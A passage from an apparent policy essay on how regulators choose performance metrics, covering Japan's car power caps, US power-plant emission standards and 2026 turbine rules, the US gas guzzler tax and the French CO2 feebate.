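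Foreign makers had not joined the agreement. A post in the forum thread *Interesting stuff JDM Legend press release* (2004) says that imported cars were exempt and that this undermined the whole arrangement. A forum post is weak evidence, but the exemption is plausible because Japan had already met foreign resistance to a related rule. In *最高速度違反による交通事故対策検討会 第１回 議事録（案）* (2008), the minutes of a Cabinet Office panel on speeding accidents, a transport ministry official explains that Japan once required a speed-warning chime in cars but made it optional, partly because foreigners called it a trade barrier, as European rules had no such device. By the early 2000s, European and American firms were advertising much more power than Japanese makers were allowed to declare for competing sports cars.

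The agreement ended quickly. The translated newspaper report of June 2004 said that the industry had decided to drop the limit. In July, according to The News Wheel, JAMA's chairman Itaru Koeda told the press that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, and called for an end to the agreement. On 7 October Honda (2004) introduced the new Legend, a large saloon with 300 horsepower, and promoted its four-wheel drive, lower weight and night vision along with its engine. In 2007 Nissan released a GT-R with 473 horsepower.

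### Power and road deaths

Koeda's reported claim is too broad, since higher speed makes a crash more likely to kill. The narrower claim that engines above 280 PS cause few of the deaths has better support. In figures the Cabinet Office gave its panel in 2008, the driver mainly responsible was speeding in about 38% of fatal accidents. But only 75 of some 5,200 fatal accidents, or 1.4%, involved a speed above 100 kilometres an hour, so most speeding deaths happened at speeds almost any car can reach.

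The makers' fuel cut-off also prevented a standard car from going faster than 180 kilometres an hour, so additional power mainly improved acceleration. More power can still lead drivers to take dangerous risks at lower speeds, and these figures cannot rule that out because they do not separate cars by power.

Road deaths fell both under the cap and after it. JAMA counted 8,326 in 2002, 4.8% fewer than the year before, and the 2008 total had reached 5,000 by 23 December. IATSS, a Japanese traffic-safety research association, attributes the further decline from 2004 to causes including better safety technology, more seatbelt use, heavier penalties for drunk driving and less speeding. Because so much else was changing, the trend is weak evidence for or against the cap.

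The 180 km/h speed limiter outlived the power cap, although it was also voluntary. A Nissan manager who represented JAMA on the panel confirmed in 2008 that the limiter was still the industry's standard. The makers had discussed a lower speed, but nobody had a technical basis for choosing one, and they could not agree. The limiter may have lasted partly because it is easy to check. A driver on a test track can see whether a car stops accelerating at 180 km/h without knowing how its engine was set up in a laboratory.

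### The 64 PS cap on kei cars

Japan's smallest and least taxed cars, called kei cars, are legally limited in size and engine displacement. In March 1990 the government raised the displacement limit from 550 to 660 cubic centimetres and allowed another 100 millimetres of length. Within five months makers had switched all the major models to the larger engines. They also agreed to limit power to 64 PS, the highest output any of them had reached. As with larger cars, the aim was to avoid a horsepower war.

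That agreement still holds. The one kei car to have exceeded it came from Caterham, a British sports-car maker outside the arrangement.

The legal limit on displacement helps sustain the 64 PS cap on kei cars, because it restricts what a maker could gain by ignoring the agreement. Mitsubishi's two-litre saloon engine produced 280 PS, or 140 PS per litre. At that rate a 660 cc engine would produce about 92 PS, so a kei maker that exceeded the cap might gain about 30 PS. The larger class had no displacement limit, and Nissan's 2007 GT-R exceeded the 280 PS cap by almost 200 horsepower. But the displacement limit cannot be the whole explanation, because Nissan also rates the Sakura, an electric kei car launched in 2022, at 64 PS, even though it has no engine displacement to limit.

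Competition probably matters more. Japanese sports cars competed with Porsches and Corvettes, and their makers also sold them abroad under power ratings that anyone could compare with the Japanese ones. Kei cars are built to a Japanese definition and sell mostly in Japan, to people who want cheap transport. The chairman of the Cabinet Office's panel said that most of them reach only about 120 kilometres an hour. Their makers also all want to keep the tax advantage, which would be harder to defend if many kei cars were fast. A firm that broke the kei agreement would risk that advantage to offer extra power that few of its customers care about.

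## Power plants: prescribed equipment, limits per unit of fuel and limits per unit of electricity

A power plant is easier to measure than a car because it stays in one place, most of its pollution leaves through a chimney, and meters record how much electricity it sells. Even so, American regulators have disagreed since 1971 about what to measure. Some of their rules in effect prescribed equipment, while others limited pollution per unit of fuel or per unit of electricity. The choice affected which coal mines found customers and which turbines plant owners had reason to buy.

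### The sulphur limit and the scrubber rule

Burning coal turns the sulphur in it into sulphur dioxide. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited large new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (MMBtu) of heat in the fuel. Owners had two main ways to meet this performance standard. They could install a scrubber, which typically sprays the exhaust with a limestone slurry that absorbs the sulphur dioxide, or buy low-sulphur coal.

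Suppose a pound of coal gives 12,000 Btu, so a plant burns about 83 pounds for each MMBtu. Every pound of sulphur produces two pounds of sulphur dioxide. If the coal is 0.7% sulphur, the plant emits 1.17 pounds of sulphur dioxide per MMBtu and complies without any control equipment. If the coal is 3% sulphur, the plant emits 5 pounds per MMBtu and needs a scrubber that removes at least 76% of it. Much of the country's low-sulphur coal lay in the West, so mines in the Midwest and northern Appalachia stood to lose customers.

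Congress changed the law in 1977 so that new plants had to remove a percentage of the pollution their untreated fuel would have caused. EPA's 1979 rule kept the ceiling of 1.2 pounds and added a requirement to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide, or at least 70% if emissions were below 0.6 pounds. Washing the coal before burning it counted towards the percentage but could seldom remove 70% alone. In practice every new coal plant needed a scrubber, although the rule did not specify any equipment.

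A percentage measures the share of pollution the equipment removes, not the amount that reaches the air. A plant without a scrubber broke the 1979 rule even if its coal released only 0.8 pounds per MMBtu. A plant burning high-sulphur coal that would have released 9 pounds could comply by removing 90%, though it still emitted 0.9 pounds.

Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler attacked the policy in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). They described an alliance between environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal, and argued that compulsory scrubbing would cost billions of dollars for little benefit. They argued that it might even make the air dirtier in the East, because scrubbers made new plants more expensive and so gave utilities a reason to keep running old plants that the rule did not cover.

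The rule's defenders argued that it protected some of the country's cleanest air, in the West. A plant there that burned coal with 0.7% sulphur had to cut its emissions from 1.17 pounds to 0.35, far below the old limit. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1981. The objection about old plants still holds regardless of anyone's motives, and it applies to any rule that is much stricter for new equipment than for old.

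### Where the law allows prescribed equipment

EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) recounts that Congress largely restored the original definition of a standard of performance in 1990. Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the agency first identifies the best adequately demonstrated system of emission reduction, taking account of its cost and side effects. It then sets the limit at the emission level that system can achieve. It generally may not require owners to install the system.

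American performance standards for power plants are therefore based on what particular equipment can achieve. Owners can choose how to comply if several methods meet the limit, but if only one does, the standard has much the same effect as an order to install it.

The Act lets EPA prescribe a design, a piece of equipment or a way of working when a numerical limit is not feasible. This exception covers pollutants that do not leave through a chimney or pipe, and sources whose emissions are impracticable to measure for technical or economic reasons. An owner can still use another method after showing that it reduces emissions at least as much.

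*Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978) involved the kind of source for which such exceptions exist. Demolishing a building can release asbestos dust in every direction, and nobody can measure how much. EPA therefore required wreckers to wet and remove asbestos before demolition, and the government prosecuted Adamo, a Detroit contractor, for failing to do so. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this requirement was not an "emission standard", the only kind of rule the law then allowed EPA to enforce by prosecution, because that term meant a limit on the quantity emitted. A regulator that can set only numerical limits has no lawful way to require sensible precautions like these against a hazard that nobody can measure. Congress had already filled this gap in 1977 by authorising design and work-practice rules.

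### Scrubber patents before and after trading

David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) examines how the form of a rule affects invention. Under the 1979 rule, a plant that had to remove 90% of its sulphur dioxide gained nothing from a scrubber that removed 95%. The 1990 law capped total emissions and, from 1995, made the largest polluters hand over a tradable allowance for every ton they emitted.

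If a plant's coal would release 50,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year without a scrubber, raising removal from 90% to 95% cuts its emissions from 5,000 tons to 2,500. At $150 per one-ton allowance, a plausible price for the late 1990s, that saves $375,000 a year.

Popp combined American scrubber patents with data from individual plants on how much pollution their scrubbers removed and what they cost to run. Patenting peaked before trading began, which counts against the simple claim that markets produce more invention than mandates do. But the kind of invention changed after the 1990 law. Earlier patents, from the years of compulsory scrubbing, made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more, while later patents were associated with higher removal rates.

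This fits the incentives well, though the number of patents also depends on demand for scrubbers. Trading let owners comply by switching coal, and cheaper rail freight had made Western coal attractive to plants far from the mines. Popp compares the periods before and after 1990, so other changes after 1990 may explain part of the improvement. His result is also more about the reward for going beyond a requirement than about the difference between design and performance standards, since a fixed limit would not have offered that reward either.

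### New Zealand's leaking buildings

*Performance-Based Regulation*, by Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead (2003), argues that performance standards work badly when the regulator can't measure performance or predict it reliably. They can also cost a small business more than following an instruction would, because the firm has to work out for itself how to comply. If the standard is vague, neither the regulator nor the firm knows in advance what will pass.

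New Zealand's building rules had several of these weaknesses. The Building Act of 1991 replaced local rules about materials and dimensions with a national code that described results. Walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and the structural frame generally had to last at least 50 years. Builders took up new styles with flat plastered walls and little or no roof overhang, often on frames of untreated timber. Water got behind the cladding and could not dry out, so the frames rotted. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of around NZ$11 billion.

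An inspector cannot tell on the day a house is finished whether it will last 50 years, so somebody has to predict that from the design. In New Zealand that person was often a council officer or a private certifier with little experience of the new cladding. Peter May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, puts much of the blame on weak accountability among builders, certifiers and officials. Official guidance on acceptable construction had also come to allow untreated timber. The case is therefore weaker evidence against performance standards than critics sometimes suggest, because a prescriptive rule with the same mistake would also have led to rotten frames.

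Large power plants are much better suited to performance standards. Many have instruments in the chimney that record emissions every hour, so a failure can be seen within days. Continuous measurement also makes it harder to keep emissions low only during a test, which became a serious problem with cars.

### Heat rate

A regulator has to divide even an accurate chimney reading by something before comparing a large plant with a small one. The 1971 rule divided by the heat in the fuel, which is convenient but ignores how much electricity the plant gets from that fuel.

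Engineers describe this with the heat rate, the number of Btu a plant burns to produce one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A lower heat rate is better. One kilowatt-hour is equivalent to 3,412 Btu, so a plant with a heat rate of 10,000 turns 34% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and a plant with a heat rate of 7,000 turns 49% of it into electricity. Heat rate also converts a limit per unit of fuel into a limit per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is 1,000 kWh:

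lb/MWh = lb/MMBtu × heat rate (Btu/kWh) ÷ 1,000

Suppose both plants emit 0.15 pounds of nitrogen oxides per MMBtu. The first emits 0.15 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1.5 pounds per MWh, and the second emits 1.05. The second plant emits 30% less for the same electricity, yet the two plants have the same emission rate under an input-based limit. The second plant's efficiency saves its owner money on fuel but does not help it meet the limit.

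In 1998 EPA switched its nitrogen oxide standard for new utility boilers from a limit per unit of fuel to a limit per unit of electricity, set at 1.6 pounds per MWh for all fuels. A plant that burned 10,000 Btu of fuel per kWh could emit up to 0.16 pounds per million Btu, while one that burned 9,000 could emit up to 0.178. Owners could comply partly by burning less fuel per MWh, which also reduced pollutants that the rule did not cover. The coal industry challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1999.

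A limit per MWh is a performance metric, but the formula shows that regulators can calculate it from an input-based figure and a conversion factor. The conversion is reliable because fuel and electricity are both metered in standard units. A similar correction to training compute would need an agreed unit of AI capability in place of the megawatt-hour.

### Useful heat, and gross and net output

A limit per unit of output requires a definition of output, and many plants sell heat as well as electricity. The exhaust of a gas turbine is several hundred degrees hot, and EPA's *Stationary Gas and Combustion Turbines* describes how plants use it to make steam. In a combined cycle plant, the steam drives a second generator. A combined heat and power plant supplies the steam to a factory or nearby buildings.

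A hypothetical plant burns 1,000 MMBtu of fuel in an hour, emits 150 pounds of nitrogen oxides, and produces 100 MWh of electricity and 100 MWh of useful heat. If only electricity counts, it emits 1.5 pounds per MWh. If all the heat counts too, it emits 0.75. The 1998 rule counted half of the heat, which gives 1.0, and EPA later raised the credit to three quarters, which gives 0.86.

Measurement can't determine which fraction is right. Steam is less versatile than electricity, which is a reason to count it for less. But without this plant, the factory would have burned about 430 MMBtu in its own boiler, at 80% efficiency, to produce the same heat. The pollution the plant avoids therefore depends on what that boiler would have emitted.

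The other dispute is over whether to count the electricity a plant uses itself. Gross output is all the electricity the generator produces, and net output is what remains after the plant has run its pumps, fans and pollution controls. Net output is closer to what customers receive, but gross output is easier to measure, especially where several generators share the same equipment. EPA proposed net output for the 1998 rule but adopted gross output.

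The gap is usually small for gas turbines. CustomsMobile's copy of *Table 1 to Subpart TTTTa of Part 60* lists the federal CO2 limit for base load turbines as 800 pounds per gross MWh or 820 per net MWh. Gross output is the default, and an owner who prefers net must petition the agency, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

The gap between gross and net emission rates grows when pollution controls use a lot of power. If carbon capture equipment used 15% of a plant's gross output, a plant that emitted 100 pounds per gross MWh would emit about 118 per net MWh. Under a gross limit, the owner gets no credit for choosing equipment that uses less electricity.

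Output-based limits also need more meters. A plant has to record its electricity, and its steam if it wants credit for the heat, over the same period as its emissions. The difference in effort is especially large for CO2. Natural gas releases about 117 pounds of CO2 per MMBtu however efficient the turbine is, so fuel records are enough to check a limit per MMBtu. Under the regulatory text published by J. J. Keller, turbines that have such a limit and may burn only uniform fuels therefore have lighter monitoring duties. But a wasteful turbine meets the limit as easily as an efficient one, so the limit controls little except the choice of fuel.

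### The turbine limits of 2026

In January 2026 EPA revised its nitrogen oxide standards for new gas turbines, and the revised standards still mainly limit emissions per unit of fuel. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) summarises the limits in parts per million (ppm) of exhaust, and the full rule gives the equivalents per MMBtu of fuel.

| New turbine burning natural gas | Share of full capacity used in a year | Limit (ppm) | Limit (lb/MMBtu) |
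|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above 45% | 5 | 0.018 |
| Large, at least 38% efficient | 45% or less | 25 | 0.092 |
| Large, less than 38% efficient | 45% or less | 9 | 0.035 |
| Medium | Above 45% | 15 | 0.055 |
| Medium | 45% or less | 25 | 0.092 |
| Small | Any | 25 | 0.092 |

An owner could meet a limit in ppm without cutting emissions, by diluting the exhaust with fresh air. The rule prevents this by converting every reading to what it would be at 15% oxygen. Suppose a turbine emits 10 ppm at 15% oxygen, and its owner adds air until the oxygen reaches 17%. The instrument now reads about 6.6 ppm, but the correction brings the figure back to 10 ppm.

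Oddly, among the large turbines in the table that run 45% of the time or less, the more efficient ones are allowed to emit nearly three times as much per unit of fuel. Burning less fuel per MWh offsets only a little of that difference. Under these limits, a turbine that is 40% efficient can release up to about 0.78 pounds of nitrogen oxides per MWh, compared with 0.33 pounds for one that is 36% efficient.

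EPA's reason is that more efficient turbines burn hotter, and hotter flames produce more nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers of large turbines above the 38% line guarantee no lower than 25 ppm from burner design alone. To get lower, an owner would have to add selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst. EPA did not consider that justified for turbines that run less. The 40% turbine burns 10% less fuel than the 36% one and so emits 10% less CO2. Whether that is worth the additional nitrogen oxides depends on how one weighs the two pollutants.

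The 38% efficiency line is also a notch. A large turbine rated at 37.9% has to meet a limit of 9 ppm, while one rated at 38% may emit 25 ppm. EPA relies on the manufacturer's own efficiency rating, so a manufacturer whose turbine falls just below the line has an incentive to raise that rating slightly.

Size works in a similar way, and it is measured by an input, the heat a turbine can burn in an hour. A turbine counts as large if it can burn more than 850 MMBtu per hour. EPA mentions a manufacturer that sells one turbine rated at 905 MMBtu per hour and 88 megawatts, and another rated at 660 MMBtu per hour and 71 megawatts. If both run 45% of the time or less, the larger one may emit about 0.36 pounds per MWh and the smaller one about 0.86. A buyer who needs about 70 megawatts can avoid the stricter limit by choosing the smaller turbine, although it is also the more efficient of the two.

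The division by use has a better justification. Pollution controls cost about the same to buy however often a turbine runs, but they remove less pollution from one that is usually idle. EPA estimated that cutting a medium turbine's emissions from 25 to 15 ppm costs $22,000 to $46,000 per ton of nitrogen oxides avoided if the turbine runs at 9% of capacity, and $8,000 to $10,000 per ton at 40%. Annual use matters for the same reason as the distance a car travels, which regulators can't take into account. EPA can account for a turbine's use because the plant already keeps fuel records.

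Temporary turbines get a 25 ppm limit and less paperwork, which could tempt an owner to call a permanent turbine temporary. Under the rule, a turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status retroactively, from the start of its operation. Replacing it with another temporary turbine does not restart the 24-month period.

EPA based the limits on manufacturers' guarantees and hourly chimney data. It rejected one-off performance tests because a turbine's emissions under test conditions may differ from its emissions at other times. For each of 26 recent large turbines with catalytic reduction and heat recovery, it calculated the level that 99.9% of four-hour averages at full load stayed below. These levels ranged from 1.5 to 8.4 ppm, with a median of 2.7 ppm.

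EPA proposed a limit of 3 ppm but adopted 5 ppm. The higher limit accommodates very efficient turbines, and some manufacturers may be able to meet it with better burners alone, which EPA wanted to encourage. Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) calls the rule far weaker than the 2024 proposal, and EPA expects the rule to cut annual emissions by at most 296 tons by 2032.

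Owners may choose a limit per unit of electricity instead of one per unit of fuel. For large turbines that run often, CustomsMobile's *Table 1 to Subpart KKKKa of Part 60* lists a fuel limit of 0.018 pounds per MMBtu and an electricity limit of 0.12 pounds per gross MWh. Their ratio implies a heat rate of about 6,700 Btu per kWh, or 51% efficiency. The option rewards efficiency without penalising waste, because a more efficient plant can gain by choosing the electricity limit and a less efficient one can stay with the fuel limit.

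Owners also have to meet the fuel-based limit as a four-hour average and the output-based limit as a 30-day average, according to *U.S. EPA Finalizes Combustion Turbine NSPS Revisions* (Fetner, 2026). Over 30 days, hours of low emissions can offset hours of high emissions. All these classes and alternatives make the rule's text hard to write correctly, and EPA (2026) has since corrected technical and typographical errors in it.

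### Carbon dioxide standards in late 2026

For a gas plant without carbon capture, a CO2 limit per MWh is in effect an efficiency standard, because burning an MMBtu of natural gas always emits nearly the same amount of CO2. An earlier federal rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller, limited gas turbines that sell much of their potential output to 1,000 pounds per gross MWh. At 117 pounds per MMBtu, that corresponds to a heat rate of about 8,500 Btu per kWh, or 40% efficiency. In 2024 EPA tightened the limit for the largest new base load turbines to 800 pounds, which requires about 50% efficiency.

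The 2024 rule set a second limit for base load turbines, 100 pounds of CO2 per MWh from 2032. The law firm Davis Polk (2024) lists the technology behind this limit as an efficient plant that captures 90% of its CO2. The limit differs from a requirement to capture 90%. A plant that would otherwise emit 800 pounds per MWh can meet it by capturing 87.5%. But if the plant's equipment captures 90% while running and is out of service for 5% of the plant's operating time, the plant averages 116 pounds per MWh and exceeds the limit.

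This difference became part of the argument over repeal. Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), accused EPA in their comments of confusing evidence that equipment can capture 90% with evidence about the resulting emission rate. APPA (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities, supported much of the repeal and objected to, among other things, the "parasitic load", the electricity that such equipment takes from its own plant.

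On 14 September 2026 EPA repealed most of the 2024 rule. According to a fact sheet from EPA (2026), the repeal removed the guidelines for existing plants that raise steam with coal, oil or gas, the capture-based limits for coal plants that undergo large modifications, and the capture-based limit for new gas turbines. The efficiency-based limits for new and rebuilt gas turbines remain, so the 800-pound limit still applies for now. The limits for new coal plants, which assume partial carbon capture, also remain.

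EPA also proposed on the same day to repeal these remaining limits. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* records a public hearing on 1 and 2 October. The agency argues that the link between American power plants and harm from climate change is too uncertain and remote for the Clean Air Act to cover. In February, EPA (2026) had likewise concluded that it lacked authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles to address climate change. In both cases EPA rejects the whole chain from emissions to harm, so a limit with a better denominator would not address its objections.

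Health and environmental groups sued within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*). On 1 October, 21 states and four cities also sued (Plumer 2026, *States Sue Over Trump’s Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*). Plumer describes the policy as erasing all limits on these emissions, which fits the pending proposal better than the final repeal. The states and cities also object that EPA has not enforced requirements for existing gas-fired plants (Lawrence 2026, *Cities, states sue EPA over power plant emissions rollback*).

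*Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal was due to take effect on 16 November and that the court had not ruled on its merits by 3 November. If EPA also completes the second repeal, new gas turbines will have no federal CO2 limit. Their owners will still get some credit for efficiency under the nitrogen oxide rule, but only if they choose the output-based option.

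## Tax thresholds written into law: the US gas guzzler tax and European CO2 bands

A small change in a gas turbine's rating can move it across EPA's 38% efficiency threshold, and car taxes contain many more such thresholds. The United States has taxed inefficient cars since model year 1980. Britain, Ireland and France began basing their car taxes on bands of CO2 per kilometre between 2001 and 2008. These taxes use performance metrics, but legislators still had to decide where to set the thresholds, when to change them and which vehicles to include.

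### How the gas guzzler tax works

Congress created the gas guzzler tax in the Energy Tax Act of 1978. The maker or importer of a new car pays it according to the model's fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg). The *Internal Revenue Code* exempts cars that achieve at least 22.5 mpg. The tax is $1,000 for a car just below that threshold and rises in ten further steps to $7,700 for a car below 12.5 mpg.

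The figure comes from a city test and a highway test that EPA used for the model year 1975. The city result counts for 55% and the highway result for 45%. EPA averages the fuel burned per mile, not the miles per gallon:

mpg = 1 / (0.55/city + 0.45/highway)

If a car achieves 18 mpg in the city test and 28 on the highway, a simple weighted average would be exactly 22.5, and the maker would owe no tax. The formula gives 21.4, so the maker owes $1,300.

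The Department of Energy's *New Cars Purchased with Low Fuel Economy Ratings Continue to be Assessed* (2021) describes this figure as unadjusted, meaning that EPA does not correct it for real driving. The figure on the showroom sticker, which EPA does correct, is typically about a fifth lower, so a car can avoid the tax with a sticker that shows 18 mpg. One advantage of using the old test is that the tax threshold kept its meaning when EPA made its stickers more realistic for 2008 models.

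### A line that stopped moving

The tax threshold rose at first, from 15 mpg for 1980 cars to 22.5 mpg for 1986 cars, because Congress had written a stricter table for each model year through 1986. In 1990 Congress doubled the charges for cars sold from January 1991 but kept the threshold at 22.5 mpg, and it has changed neither since.

The dollar amounts are not linked to inflation. By 2025, American consumer prices were a little under 2.4 times their 1991 level, so the top rate would have to be about $18,000 to cost a buyer as much in real terms as it did in 1991. It is still $7,700, which is worth about $3,300 in 1991 money, less than the $3,850 top rate before Congress doubled it.

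Technical progress has also weakened the tax threshold. In the laboratory figures used for federal fuel economy standards, the average new passenger car achieved about 28 mpg in 1991 and nearly 40 by the late 2010s. A car exactly at the threshold therefore burned about a quarter more fuel per mile than the average new car in 1991, and about three quarters more by the late 2010s. Most of the models still taxed are sports cars or luxury cars, according to the Department of Energy. Even the top rate adds less than 4% to the price of a $200,000 car, so the tax probably changes few buyers' minds.

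The gas guzzler tax remains law in late 2026. In August, the eCFR still included the rule requiring carmakers to state the tax on a car's fuel economy label. In September, the Trump administration rolled back Biden-era fuel efficiency rules (Merino, 2026, *Trump rolls back Biden fuel-efficiency rules*). Those rules govern each carmaker's fleet average under a different statute, and only Congress can repeal the tax.

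### The vehicles outside the boundary

The tax does not apply to pickups, minivans or sport utility vehicles (SUVs). EPA's *Gas Guzzler Tax* explains that these types were not widely available in 1978, and a 2011 EPA document with the same title adds that they were a relatively small fraction of the fleet. Light trucks, the legal class that contains most of them, made up a little over a fifth of new vehicles at the time. By 2023, ordinary saloons and estate cars had shrunk to about a quarter of the market.

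Congress also made the exemption hard to change by tying it to the Department of Transportation's rules as they stood on 9 November 1978, the day the tax became law. Any vehicle those rules classed as a non-passenger automobile is exempt. The department later reclassified many two-wheel-drive SUVs as passenger cars for its fleet standards, but this did not change the tax definition. The tax also applies only to vehicles weighing up to 6,000 pounds unloaded. Congress removed this limit for limousines in 1990 and restored it in 2005, so limousines above it are exempt again.

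The gas guzzler tax's 22.5 mpg threshold and its exemption for trucks are both outdated, but fixing one would not fix the other. If Congress raised the threshold to 35 mpg, many more cars would be taxed, but a 20 mpg pickup would still be exempt, which would give buyers another reason to choose the pickup. Raising the threshold alone could therefore make the effect of the exemption worse. If Congress instead extended the existing tax to trucks, the maker would owe $1,700 on each such pickup, but nearly all ordinary cars would remain untaxed.

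A fault in the boundary is also harder to notice. A government can see from its receipts that fewer cars are being taxed, but exempt vehicles never appear in those receipts, so someone has to check sales across the whole market to find out how much the tax misses.

There is little evidence that the tax itself caused much of the shift to trucks. Petrol was cheap in the 1990s, many families liked SUVs, and federal fleet standards were also less strict for trucks. Those standards did lead to some redesign of cars near the boundary between cars and light trucks. In 2004 Subaru slightly raised the ground clearance of its Outback saloon, which let it count the car as a light truck.

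### Cars that just clear a step

Each step in the gas guzzler table is a notch, like the extra tax that Italy charged on cars above two litres. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) used the official ratings of American cars to see whether carmakers respond to such steps.

Engineers have no technical reason to prefer 22.5 mpg to 22.4, so without a tax about as many models should have one rating as the other. If many more models sit just above a step than just below it, makers must have adjusted the ratings. Sallee and Slemrod found this pattern at the steps of the tax. They also found it where the only reward was a higher number on the mandatory fuel economy label. Labels round to the nearest whole number, so a car rated at 24.5 mpg is labeled 25 and one rated at 24.4 is labeled 24.

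Bunching like this shows that makers influenced the ratings, but it doesn't show how. They can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon with different tyres, a thinner oil or a new setting in the engine's computer. Such changes are redesign, and the car burns slightly less fuel, at least in the test.

The tax saving is out of proportion to the fuel saved. Over 150,000 miles, a car at 22.4 mpg burns about 6,696 gallons and a car at 22.5 mpg burns about 6,667. Raising a car from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg therefore saves about 30 gallons and $1,000 in tax, or about $34 per gallon. Improving the car further, from 22.5 to 23.4 mpg, saves another 256 gallons but no more tax.

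A maker has reason to spend almost $1,000 per car to cross the line, even though the fuel saved may be worth only $100, so most of that spending is a waste for society. Sallee and Slemrod derive a summary statistic for the welfare effect of such behaviour, and economists can also apply it to notches in other policies. A tax that rose smoothly, by about $100 for each tenth of a mile per gallon lost, would remove the jump, and makers would gain from any improvement in a taxed car's fuel economy.

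### CO2 bands in Britain, Ireland and France

Britain largely kept Dalton's flat annual tax until the end of the century. Cars first registered from March 2001 were taxed in four CO2 bands, the lowest for cars emitting up to 150 grams per kilometre and the highest for those emitting more than 185. The annual tax on a petrol car was only about £55 higher in the top band than in the bottom one, too little to influence many buyers. Later governments added bands and widened the differences in tax between them.

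Ireland made a bigger change in July 2008. Its registration tax had been 22.5%, 25% or 30% of a car's price, depending on engine size. The new tax ranged from 14% to 36% across seven CO2 bands, and Ireland based its annual car tax on the same bands.

France introduced its *bonus-malus* in January 2008. It is a feebate, which charges buyers of high-emitting cars and pays a rebate to buyers of low-emitting ones. *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation* (D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin, 2011) gives the original scale of charges and rebates.

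| CO2 (g/km) | Payment to or charge on the buyer | Share of 2007 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 61 to 100 | €1,000 rebate | 0.0% |
| 101 to 120 | €700 rebate | 18.4% |
| 121 to 130 | €200 rebate | 10.2% |
| 131 to 160 | None | 45.4% |
| 161 to 165 | €200 charge | 3.2% |
| 166 to 200 | €750 charge | 15.9% |
| 201 to 250 | €1,600 charge | 5.0% |
| Above 250 | €2,600 charge | 1.9% |

A buyer who chose a car emitting 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre instead of 121 received €500 more. Over 200,000 kilometres, that one-gram difference amounts to 0.2 tonnes of CO2, so the state paid €2,500 per tonne avoided. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues value the damage from a tonne at €32.

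Buyers reacted at once. Cars in the 101 to 120 gram band rose from about 20% of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% at the start of 2009. Average new-car emissions fell only about 5% relative to the earlier trend, because many people switched to cars that barely qualified. *Practical lessons in vehicle efficiency policy*, from the clean-transport research group ICCT, says carmakers also learned to design cars that tested just below the cut-offs. But cars were already bunching there in 2007, because the French bands mostly followed the European energy label's bands, which France already used to tax company cars.

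The €700 rebate was less than 5% of the price of a typical car in its band, so the money alone hardly explains the size of the reaction. *Disentangling Sources of Vehicle Emissions Reduction in France* (D'Haultfœuille, Durrmeyer and Février, 2016) found that French buyers' tastes shifted towards low-emitting cars, at times matching the introduction of the energy label in late 2005 and the feebate in 2008. A band may influence buyers partly because it shows them which cars the government regards as clean.

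### Why the French rebates could raise emissions

The feebate lowered grams of CO2 per kilometre, the measure it was based on. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues estimated its effect on total CO2 emissions, which also depend on how many cars people buy and how far they drive them.

The study combined the registration records of all new French cars with a 2007 survey of household travel. It compared September to November 2007, before the scheme, with March to May 2008, leaving out the months between because buyers had rushed to register high-emitting cars in December, before the charge began. It then used a model of car choice to estimate what people would have bought in spring 2008 without the scheme.

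In the model, the feebate raised car sales by 13.2%, because the rebates made many popular small cars cheaper while relatively few buyers paid a charge. Making a car releases about 5.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of vehicle, so the emissions from making the extra cars quickly exceeded those saved on the road.

| Effect on CO2, in thousands of tonnes per quarter | Spring 2008 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
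| Buyers choose lower-emitting models | −80 | −895 |
| Driving costs less, so people drive more | +6 | +496 |
| More people have a new or additional car | +10 | +1,691 |
| Factories make more cars | +232 | +232 |
| Owners change how long they keep each car | not counted | −495 |
| Total | +168 | +1,030 |

The short-run total is about 1.2% of emissions from French households' cars. Without the factory emissions, the scheme would have reduced CO2. The total would also be smaller if some buyers had only brought a purchase forward from autumn to spring, because the scheme would then have caused fewer extra sales than the model assumes. As a check, the researchers estimated the effect on 2007 sales as if the scheme had started a year earlier. The estimate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes it less likely that an existing trend produced the main result.

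The long-run estimate, a rise of 9% to 14%, is much less reliable. It assumes that one quarter's surge in sales continues until the whole fleet has turned over, which takes about 20 years, and that France ends up with 8% to 13% more cars. It also leaves out cleaner models that makers might develop because of the scheme, though total emissions still rose when the researchers added a 5% cut in every car's emissions. The 2014 published article, also called *The environmental effect of green taxation*, still concludes that the scheme was bad for the environment but treats feebates as potentially efficient if governments design them carefully.

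Other studies are more favourable. Ecofys and adelphi's *Bonus-Malus Vehicle Incentive System in France* (2018) estimates that a similar scheme in Germany could save 1.0 to 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2030, about 1% of German transport emissions in 2017. The French result counts against generous rebates more than against taxing CO2. If France had charged more buyers and given rebates to fewer, the scheme would have subsidised fewer extra cars.

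### The shift to diesel

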